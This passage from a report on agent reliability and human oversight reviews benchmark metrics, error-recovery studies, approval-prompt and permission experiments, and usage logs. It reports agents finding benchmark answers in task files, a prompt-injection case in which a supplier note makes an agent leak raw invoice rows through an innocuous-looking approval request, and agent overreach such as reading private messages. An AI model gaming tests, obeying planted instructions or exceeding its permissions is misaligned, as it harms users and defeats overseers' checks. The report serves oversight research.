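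The agents also gave their confidence only after finishing the task, when any refund would already have gone out. A retailer that wants to hold doubtful payments needs a confidence score before the agent makes the payment call, and would have to test that score separately.

### What a safety score of 0.99 can hide

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

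safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of tasks and the average severity of its violations is 0.5, it scores 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. In 10,000 refund conversations, it would commit 200 violations. An agent that commits only 100 violations in the same number of conversations, all at the maximum severity of 1, also scores 0.99.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because a safety score of 0.99 would raise an agent with 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions to about 0.85. They instead treat a decline in safety as a separate constraint.

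The severity scale is also lenient. GPT-4o is instructed to rate each error from 0 to 10, with 6 to 8 for high-severity errors such as exposing personal data. The formula treats those ratings as medium, with a weight of 0.5, and gives full weight only to ratings above 8. A retailer that considers leaking customer data a severe failure would need to change the weights.

Recent models broke the τ-bench rules less often than older ones. The rules prohibited unauthorised changes, wrong charges and refunds, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who push for exceptions. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, so a company testing a refund agent should probably report them separately.

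### What the fault test measures

On the dashboard, eight of the 15 agents score a perfect 1.00 for coping with tool failures, including one with only 16.7% accuracy. These scores are weak evidence of error recovery because the metric divides accuracy with faults by accuracy without them, so an agent that usually fails can still get full marks. The metric also doesn't show whether the agent noticed a fault, how it responded, or whether it reversed any side effects.

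Few faults reached the agents. In the published pseudocode, a fault occurs on 20% of calls, but the testing software then automatically retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive retries. The agent receives an error only if all three retries fail, which happens on about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021). When the agent receives an error, the real call has not run, so it has no unconfirmed payment to trace.

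A fuller test would check whether the agent detects a problem, diagnoses the cause, repairs it, undoes any side effects, and tells someone when it can't. Several 2026 benchmarks measure parts of this sequence.

### Detecting and diagnosing mistakes

Many of an agent's own mistakes produce no error message. If the refund agent picks the wrong order, the payment system still reports a successful payment. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes in agents that operate a desktop computer. They collected 619 failed attempts by six models and identified the decisive mistake in each. They then restored the computer to a point up to 25 steps after the mistake and let the same agent continue.

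Without a hint, the agents noticed a problem in only 20% to 38% of cases. GPT 5.5 had the highest rate, although it completed 85% of the tasks when it started from scratch. Its few failures may have been unusually hard ones. Across the models, a mistake typically went unnoticed for 17 steps, and 60% of mistakes were noticed only at the final step.

Delay made recovery much harder. The agents could see only their latest 20 screenshots, and none of them recovered without help when they resumed 25 steps after the mistake. When a mistake had spread from one application to another, the agents usually corrected what was on the screen without going back to the source. A refund agent could similarly correct the confirmation email but leave the wrong amount in the payment system.

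Agents also had trouble diagnosing their mistakes. Telling them that a mistake existed brought only about a third of the improvement that came from also telling them its location and type. The fuller hint raised recovery by up to 20.3 percentage points, yet even the strongest models still failed in more than half of the runs. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested more than ten models on 10,626 cases in which agents call several tools in parallel. Even the best models struggled with errors that spread over several turns and with tool failures that gave no explicit warning.

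### Repairing the error and telling the user

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, compared how well models repair the same error. They took 129 mistakes that agents had made by themselves in simulated phone support, banking and everyday apps. Twelve models then resumed from the moment after each mistake, with four levels of help. GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini did not run the everyday-app tasks.

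A complete recovery required the agent to correct the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. In customer conversations, it also had to follow company policy, tell the user about the error and make no false claims.

| Help given | Complete recoveries, GPT-6.1-sol | Complete recoveries, all models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 15% | 2% |
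| Location of the wrong action | 16% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 27% | 5% |

These rates include 15 errors that no available action could fix and 57 for which the researchers knew of no fix. On the errors with a known fix in phone support and scripted tool tasks, the best model recovered completely in 54% of runs with a plan. Half of the twelve models still recovered completely in fewer than 10% of them.

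Knowing where an error is seems to help only models that can already work out how to fix it. In the customer conversations, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 24% of errors without help and 37% when told where they were. The other eleven models corrected none until they had a plan. This may be why Hu and colleagues found a larger benefit from locating the error, although their hint also named the type of error and their agents used a desktop.

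Task success was a poor sign that an agent had fixed an error. In the app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the original test left the error in place, including some that left a duplicate payment. Conversely, Llama-3.3-70B with a plan corrected 26% of the errors in customer conversations but never completed what the user wanted. If a rubric counts task success as evidence of error recovery, an agent could therefore get full marks despite leaving a duplicate payment in place.

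In the scripted tool tasks, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error with a plan later undid the correction. A tester should therefore check the records both immediately after the correction and at the end of the task.

General advice about recovering from errors does not reliably help agents. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared such advice with a neutral reminder when tools failed in a software project system. In the main comparison, the advice changed success rates by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points. A revised version did better in a later study, with 161 correct results in 192 planned runs against 142 for neutral feedback. Stronger models already completed the recoverable cases without the advice. A supplier that adds "recover carefully from errors" to an agent's instructions should test the effect before claiming credit for it.

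Agents also differed in whether they admitted a mistake. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of conversations, and no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, some models disclosed the error without fixing it. For example, gpt-oss-20b told the user in 61% of conversations but corrected nothing. Disclosure still helps, because a customer who knows about a wrong refund can complain to someone who can correct it.

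Most of these tests give little credit for passing a case to a supervisor, which is different from telling the customer. GAIA accepts only an exact answer, so an agent that stops and asks for help fails the task. Dokme and colleagues accept a handover after a successful correction, but don't count it as a complete recovery. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that an agent behaves reliably when it recognises gaps in its reasoning and escalates to a person. A retailer that wants doubtful refunds to reach a clerk would need a test that counts a justified handover as a success.

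### Undoing side effects

A lost confirmation is especially dangerous for an agent that makes payments. If the connection drops after the bank completes a refund but before the confirmation arrives, the agent receives an error. It may then try again and pay twice. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that some common agent frameworks retry failed tools automatically, including one Google plugin that makes up to three attempts.

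In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in twelve workflows, including subscription payments and bank transfers. They ran each workflow with and without the fault so that they could count recovery only in cases where the agent succeeded without it. Agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 with simple retries recovered in 78% of those cases when the fault came before the payment or other change, but in only 21% when the confirmation was lost. Retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 58% of trials.

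Four workflows allowed the researchers to place the fault at three different moments. These are the recovery rates for the same two models:

| Response to the error | Before the change | During the change | After the change, with the confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the current state, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

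An idempotency key is a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore the copy. It helped little here because many of the receiving systems didn't support it. When the researchers added support across all twelve workflows, recovery after a lost confirmation rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared.

The duplicates came partly from the testing software, which set the retry rule, so they show how much recovery depends on the systems around the agent. A retailer could prevent most double refunds without changing the agent by making its payment system recognise repeats. A rubric that scores only the agent's behaviour would miss this safeguard. A high score in the Princeton fault test doesn't rule out duplicates, because the test's faults occur before the real call runs.

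Agents sometimes need to reverse a change. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can restore a computer to an earlier state. An attempt passes only if the screen matches and the remaining steps of a previously successful run still produce the original result. Running those steps catches differences that the screenshot doesn't show, such as a changed settings file. Agents seldom restored an earlier state on their own, but success rose more than tenfold when the researchers used a separate procedure that specified the state to restore.

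That test doesn't fit harm that nobody can fully reverse. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, another 2026 framework, defines recovery as reaching a safe state in which the original harm is reduced as far as possible. If the refund agent paid a stranger, for example, the best response might be to alert the bank, stop further payments and compensate the right customer.

Some errors cannot be fixed once the agent has made them. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 task histories step by step to see when a fix stopped being possible. In all nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, the mistaken action itself ruled out a fix. In another 14 cases, the error was still fixable at the end. For irreversible payments, a prior limit or approval step matters more than a good recovery score.

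### The MLCommons maturity ladder

The industry consortium MLCommons plans to test these properties in a fixed order. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani et al., 2025) proposes six levels for an agent's performance on a specific task.

| Level | What the agent has shown |
|---|---|
| R0, research grade | It may be able to do the task |
| R1, capable | It can do the task in usual circumstances |
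| R2, bounded | It stays within its supported tasks |
| R3, confidential, controlled and robust | It protects private information, gets consent for consequential actions and lets the user veto them, and handles unusual cases |
| R4, secure | It resists attacks and misuse |
| R5, reliable | It behaves predictably, explains its actions and meets the remaining requirements |

The levels apply separately to each task, so an agent could reach R3 for refunds but only R0 for negotiating with suppliers. MLCommons won't build a test for a higher level until agents do well enough on the level below. This saves effort, since few buyers would care whether an agent is secure if it can't do the job.

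When the first version came out in December 2025, no task had moved beyond R0. For airline bookings, retail orders and phone support, the working group looked at how often agents succeeded four times in a row. An agent with a 90% success rate per attempt would do that only 66% of the time. Vending machine management was the closest to R1, but the group wanted to examine it further.

The order has a drawback for oversight. Control comes at R3 and predictability at R5, so a company that deploys an agent before anyone has built the R1 test for its task would have no ladder result for control. A retailer already using a refund agent should test the stop button now, whatever level the agent has reached.

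McGregor and colleagues also hold that a low score on a research benchmark shows that an agent isn't ready, but a high score may come from exploiting the test. The Princeton team found that agents in its own work could find GAIA answers in a task file or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark, and then fixed the problem.

### Whether reliability follows from capability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that these tests will still be needed as models improve. They accept that an agent that always succeeds would be perfectly consistent, and well calibrated if it always reported 100% confidence, but say that current agents are far from perfect. At the same accuracy, one agent may fail on a fixed set of tasks that engineers can identify, while another may fail on a different set each time. They also expect harder benchmarks to replace those that agents master, so a gap between actual and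 perfect performance should remain for the foreseeable future.

Their own results give the objection some support. The six most accurate agents on the dashboard are also the six with the highest overall reliability. The Brier score contributes to this pattern because it tends to rise with accuracy. The claim that reliability has barely improved also depends on the scale, since several metrics were already close to their maximum and had little room to rise.

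The reply is still convincing for particular dimensions. The most accurate agent can barely tell its successes from its failures. Two agents with accuracies of 27.6% and 46.7% have the same overall reliability, 0.76.

Training experiments provide stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on more examples of successful work, which raised its success rate from a clean start from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Training on examples of recovery worked better. The resulting model succeeded on only 24.5% of tasks from a clean start, but it recovered from 14.9% of the situations in which the much stronger Kimi-K3 had failed, compared with 12.0% for Kimi-K3 itself. General ability and recovery tend to rise together across models, but a developer can improve one without the other.

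Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A tool for generating ideas should give different answers each time, and an agent that tries several approaches may find a better one. The Princeton team agrees and suggests that users leave out metrics that don't suit their purpose. The retailer would want the same refund decision each time but might not mind whether the agent looked up the order or the returns policy first.

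### How far the Princeton results reach

The scores on the twelve metrics come from two benchmarks, and 26 airline tasks are a small sample of customer service. The team also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) for each benchmark. A different scaffold could change how often the agent retries or checks its work. The scores therefore apply to the combination of model and scaffold, and a buyer can't assume that another product built on the same model would score the same.

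The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgements, which the researchers have not yet checked against human judgements. The researchers may also overstate consistency, because they set random variation to zero and some agents need more variation to reach their best accuracy. The tests cover ordinary faults but not deliberate attacks.

The results also go out of date when the agent changes. Pan and colleagues say a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use, and that any change to the model, instructions or tools calls for retesting the affected parts. If the retailer connected its refund agent to a new payment system, it would need to repeat the tests for lost confirmations and double payments, even if the model stayed the same.

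## Experiments with people: trust, approval and control

To measure how well people supervising an agent notice its mistakes, researchers give them work that contains known errors and count how many they catch. Tests of the agent alone can't measure this. These experiments are relevant to the trust and control dimensions of a rubric, and they show that people can feel in control of an agent while missing many of its mistakes.

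### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. People trust an agent when they expect it to help them reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Whether they rely on it also depends on things like their workload and their confidence in their own ability. A clerk who distrusts the refund agent may still approve everything it proposes because the queue is long.

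Misuse means relying on automation too much, and disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

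Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when the automation's ability changes, and specificity is whether people trust particular functions instead of the system as a whole. A clerk whose trust is specific might approve refunds to payment cards quickly but check every refund to a gift card.

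A rubric should score whether people rely on an agent when it is right and reject its output when it is wrong. In this invented example, three clerks each review the same 100 refunds, 5 of which are wrong.

| Clerk | Correct refunds approved, out of 95 | Wrong refunds approved, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 95 | 5 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 |
| Checks the doubtful cases | 92 | 1 |

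A criterion that rewards trust favours the first clerk, and one that counts only blocked errors favours the second. A reader needs both columns to identify the third clerk as the best supervisor.

Trust questionnaires can't replace these counts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Participants' trust scores correlated strongly with their general propensity to trust automation (0.70). That propensity had almost no correlation with how well the tasks turned out (0.01) and a weak negative one with how well people's trust in the results was calibrated (−0.17). A high trust score may therefore reflect a person's general trust in automation more than the agent itself.

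CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for healthcare agents recommends that evaluators read user feedback alongside measures of correctness and safety, not as a substitute for them.

### Levels of autonomy

People's ability to catch an agent's mistakes depends partly on which tasks it leaves to them. Automation researchers commonly divide automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have a different level of automation. The refund agent might look up orders and check the policy on its own but leave the decision and the payment to a clerk.

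In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a five-level scale for AI agents, with each level named after the role it leaves to the person.

| Person's role | Division of work | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person directs the work and the agent helps on request | A clerk asks the agent to find an order |
| Collaborator | The person and the agent plan and work together | The agent checks the policy while the clerk writes the reply |
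| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the person's knowledge or preferences | The agent asks whether a loyal customer deserves an exception |
| Approver | The agent asks only at risky or preset points | A clerk approves refunds of $50 or more |
| Observer | The agent works alone, and the person monitors it and can stop it | A clerk watches a list of payments |

The retailer sets these roles. CHAI's Autonomy Index instead measures a result, the share of a workflow's steps that an agent completes correctly, within its permissions and without human intervention. An agent that does this for 9 of 12 steps scores 0.75, whatever role its supervisor has.

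Neither the role nor the index shows how well a person supervises. This matters most for approvers and observers, who see little of the work before they have to judge it. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that any standard for Article 14 of the AI Act has to address the oversight gap that autonomous multi-step work creates.

### What happens when automation fails

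Before language-model agents existed, researchers compared lower and higher degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and process control. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 of these experiments using Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Routine performance, measured in 16 of the experiments, tended to improve as automation increased (tau of 0.51). In the nine that also tested a breakdown, people who had to take over by hand tended to do worse when the degree of automation had been higher (−0.34). Awareness of the situation also tended to fall (−0.29).

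The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, as an agent does when it decides on refunds. In the experiments that made this change, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. These correlations show how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much, because few of the original papers reported the size of the effect.

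Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning tested the trade-off with expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator and reported that it didn't appear (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study wasn't a proper test (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*). Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their doubts in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). It is therefore uncertain how far the trade-off applies to experienced staff.

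The breakdowns in the meta-analysis also differ from the way agents usually fail, because the automation stopped and people took over. A refund agent that picks the wrong order keeps working, and people take over only if they notice the mistake. Experiments with language-model agents test this kind of failure more directly.

### What an approval prompt shows

An approval prompt usually describes only the agent's next action, which may look harmless out of context. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing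 in the request reveals that the file contains the raw rows.

Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts with 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
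| Adds the exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Adds the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when prompts gave more information. The benefit of the last step, which only reorganised the facts, is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The summary also showed no benefit when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest prompts.

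Volunteers took about twice as long to decide with the fuller prompts as with the short description, and their average score on a workload questionnaire rose from 27 to 43 or 44. They also rejected legitimate requests slightly more often. The summaries they saw were always correct, but a deployed system would sometimes miss a violation.

### Fewer prompts and standing rules

Asking people for approval less often might help if too many prompts wear them down. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking for approval. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

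| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Average time, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model screens the actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Participants set rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The screening model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with only three necessary ones. These participants still blocked no more overreach than people who decided on all 18 actions. Cutting the number of prompts didn't improve judgement by itself, although 18 prompts are probably too few to exhaust anyone.

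The standing rules did worst, mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 133 of 199 overreach actions. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants still reported high control under all three designs, so a rubric that relied on their ratings would not have shown the difference between them.

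Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 allowed the call, and some of them may have welcomed it. Reading private messages is a clearer case of overreach, and 12 of the 34 allowed that too. Yan also put all of the last recruits in the standing-rules group instead of assigning them at random, which weakens the comparison with that group.

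### Checking plans and finished work

Reviewing an agent's plan gives people a chance to catch errors before the agent acts. In one experiment, He and colleagues compared four versions of their agent, varying whether people could edit its plan and whether they could correct its actions during the work. Three of the six tasks began with a flawed plan and three with a perfect one.

People found it very hard to tell flawed plans from perfect ones. Their trust in a plan barely correlated with its quality (0.06). Trust calibration ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 out of 1 on the flawed plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 on the perfect ones, because many people trusted both. Editing raised the average quality of the worst plan from 2.0 to about 2.35 out of 5, but lowered that of the perfect plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

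Letting people intervene while the agent worked helped in one task, where the agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could correct its actions, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%, though most were still wrong. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so its error rates are out of date, but people may still find it hard to recognise a plausible but flawed plan.

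Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people checking finished work. Each of 36 programmers used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. In one task with a silent defect, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's total.

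The programmers resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Most had made some effort:

- In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks.
- In 40, they tested something relevant to the task's requirements.
- In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what that evidence meant.

In 23 cases, the largest group that fell short, people had done only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. A log would record these checks, so counting a reviewer's checks is a poor way to score oversight. The instructions had warned everyone that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. A rubric that gives credit for warning reviewers about automation bias, which Article 14 mentions, may therefore reward a measure that has little effect.

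Programming skill mattered more than experience with agentic AI tools, which made no measurable difference. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. For the refund agent, this suggests choosing supervisors who know refunds well over those who have used the agent for longer.

### Explanations, warnings and confidence

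A clearer explanation of the agent's work can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps in the trace. Twelve employees of a large technology company used the display and a standard trace to judge a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong.

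The 12 participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the standard one. When they spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the standard one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6. These figures are rough because so few people took part. One likely cause of the higher confidence is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong.

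Explanations of the overall process may be especially misleading. In an earlier study with 12 other people, which compared three designs, participants found errors least often when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

A displayed confidence score could mislead people in a similar way, since most agents' confidence was little help in the Princeton tests of simulated customer service. Even a good score may not be enough, because an earlier experiment with AI predictions, cited by He and colleagues, concluded that calibrating people's trust does not by itself improve their decisions.

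The reviewer's own confidence is no better as a warning sign. Programmers in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the silent defects they failed to resolve. After seeing the results of their first three tasks, they resolved more defects, but their confidence did not become a noticeably better warning sign.

Showing people evidence of a failure may briefly help them catch silent defects. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. A retailer that uses occasional drills to keep clerks alert would need to measure how long the effect lasts.

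### What carries over from older research

People accepted many wrong outputs in all of the experiments with agents, which is consistent with automation bias, but most of the experiments don't isolate it. Some errors are simply hard to see, so showing that people deferred to the agent would require comparing them with people who did the same work without it. The share of silent defects resolved ranged from 8% to 75% across the programming tasks.

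These experiments leave the older trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure largely untested. They show that people miss errors when they review an agent's plans, actions or finished work, but they don't show whether the same person would do worse after months as an observer than after months as a collaborator. Loss of skill would also take longer than a single session to appear.

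Fatigue is another gap in these experiments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that repeated prompts lead people to stop paying close attention, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users set their agents to approve everything automatically. Both points are plausible, but Hossain and colleagues asked for only 12 decisions per person and Yan for at most 18, so neither experiment can show how well a clerk decides after 200 prompts in a shift.

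Errors were also far more common in the experiments than a retailer would accept. Half the approval requests in one experiment involved errors, as did 7 of the 18 actions in another and two thirds of the programming tasks. People who expect an error every few minutes probably look harder than people who see one or two an hour, so people at work could catch a smaller share of errors.

### A reviewer with 200 actions a day

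Suppose the refund agent takes 200 actions a day, 5% of them are wrong, and a clerk has to approve each one. That makes 10 errors a day. A clerk who catches 70% of them lets 3 through. If the prompts tire the clerk and the catch rate falls to 30%, 7 get through. Over 250 working days, that adds 1,000 errors. The retailer would get full marks in both cases on a criterion that covers only whether the agent needs approval.

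The rates from the prompt experiment give a rough idea of what a better prompt might do here. With the short description, the clerk would approve 5 or 6 of the 10 errors, wrongly reject about 16 of the 190 correct actions, and take about 54 minutes to make all 200 decisions. With the fullest prompt, the clerk would approve only 2 or 3 errors, but would reject about 27 correct actions and take about 111 minutes.

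The extra hour could easily be justified if the three errors it stops are payments to strangers, but probably not if they are wrong shipping fees. The retailer could use the fuller prompt only for payments that staff can't reverse, and let small, reversible refunds go through without a prompt.

A tester can measure the clerk's catch rate by planting errors among ordinary requests and blocking the erroneous actions from taking effect. With 20 planted errors, a clerk with a 70% catch rate should find about 14, and one with a 30% rate about 6. The weaker clerk would find 10 or more only about 5% of the time, so even this small test would usually be enough to distinguish them. The tester should run it both early and late in a shift, and count how many correct actions the clerk rejects.

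### Which criteria bear on oversight

Four criteria follow from these results, though the evidence for them isn't equally direct.

| Criterion | What to measure | Support from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability of errors | Share of planted errors that reviewers reject, and of correct actions they approve | Direct: fuller prompts went with fewer unsafe approvals |
| Time to intervene | Time a reviewer needs to judge an action, against the time before it takes effect | Partial: programmers spent 10.8 minutes on silent defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed |
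| Reviewer workload | Prompts and review minutes per shift, and the catch rate early and late | Partial: fuller prompts took more effort, but sessions were short |
| Reversibility | Share of the agent's effects that staff can undo, and how long they have to do it | Indirect: people missed errors under every design |

The case for reversibility rests more on arithmetic than on a direct test. If even the good clerk misses 3 errors a day, the damage depends on how much staff can still fix the next morning. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permission requests, suggests that the prompt should show whether the user can recover from an action.

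Time to intervene needs two tests, one for how long a person takes to recognise a problem and one for how long they take to stop the agent. The experiments measured how long people took to judge requests or finished work, not how quickly they could stop an agent that was already acting. A clerk may need four minutes to recognise a run of double payments and two seconds to press the stop button, so a rubric that covers only the button press leaves out most of the delay.

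Other common criteria are weaker evidence of oversight. User satisfaction, reported control and reviewers' confidence can all be high even when people miss errors. Process explanations and green ticks may raise confidence more than accuracy, and users who can set their own rules may not use them to block anything. These features can still make an agent easier to use, so a rubric could score them under usability and credit them for oversight only if they help people catch more errors in a test.

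Approval is also only one part of supervision. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began overseeing their agents during configuration and planning. A retailer that caps the refund agent at $50 per payment limits the harm from any error the clerk misses, and a rubric should credit that cap separately from the clerk's performance.

### What a formal approval step still does

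This is arguably too high a standard for approval. Even with the least informative prompt, volunteers refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests, all of which an agent working without approval would have carried out. In the refund example, the tired clerk still stops 3 errors a day. It is therefore reasonable for evaluators to start by checking whether approval is required, provided they also check other things.

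Approval also establishes who agreed to an action, which helps an investigator and gives the approver a reason to take care. It could deter misuse too, because an employee who wants the agent to refund a friend takes a bigger risk if a colleague has to approve the payment. Even a colleague who catches few honest errors might have this effect, since the employee can't know which requests will get a close look. The experiments described here didn't test deterrence or deliberate fraud, so they give no reason to dismiss this benefit.

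However, Dissanayake and colleagues point out that a person can be formally responsible for an agent's work without understanding it well enough to exercise that responsibility. Some of their participants accepted code they couldn't fully follow. Giving such a person final approval may protect the company more than its customers.

A rubric can credit approval under accountability. The anchors could require that the log names the approver, that the approver isn't the person who made the request, and that the approver had enough information and time to refuse. The last condition matters most to the clerk. If the prompt showed only a file name and the queue allowed sixteen seconds to decide, the log would show who approved the transfer but not whether the clerk could have known what was in the file.

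## Records and incident reports of agents in use

Logs of everyday use cover far more people and actions than any experiment with approval prompts, and they record people doing their own work. The logs show how much freedom people give agents and how often people intervene, but rarely whether intervention was needed.

### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that other companies build on its models. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt a turn, the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

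| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. They may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

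Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, so a rubric shouldn't give credit for the number of questions alone.

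Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. In a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements too and tended to overestimate human involvement, so 73% is probably too high. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for the most complex work and 87% for the simplest.

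Agents in business workflows seem to get less freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners. Its main results come from 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Some teams gave the agent read-only access or made it work in a copy of the real system until its changes had passed checks.

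Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues recruited many participants through professional networks and events, and finished in November 2025. They advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Evidence for a rubric may also be scarce, because 15 of the 20 teams they interviewed evaluated their agents without a set of test tasks with known answers.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined whether people review agents' work at all, using pull requests (proposed code changes) in public AI projects at 224 organisations. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI authorship. About 80% of the others had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor,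 so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, fell from about 50% in early 2024, before they had such tools, to below 30%.

### What the logs leave out

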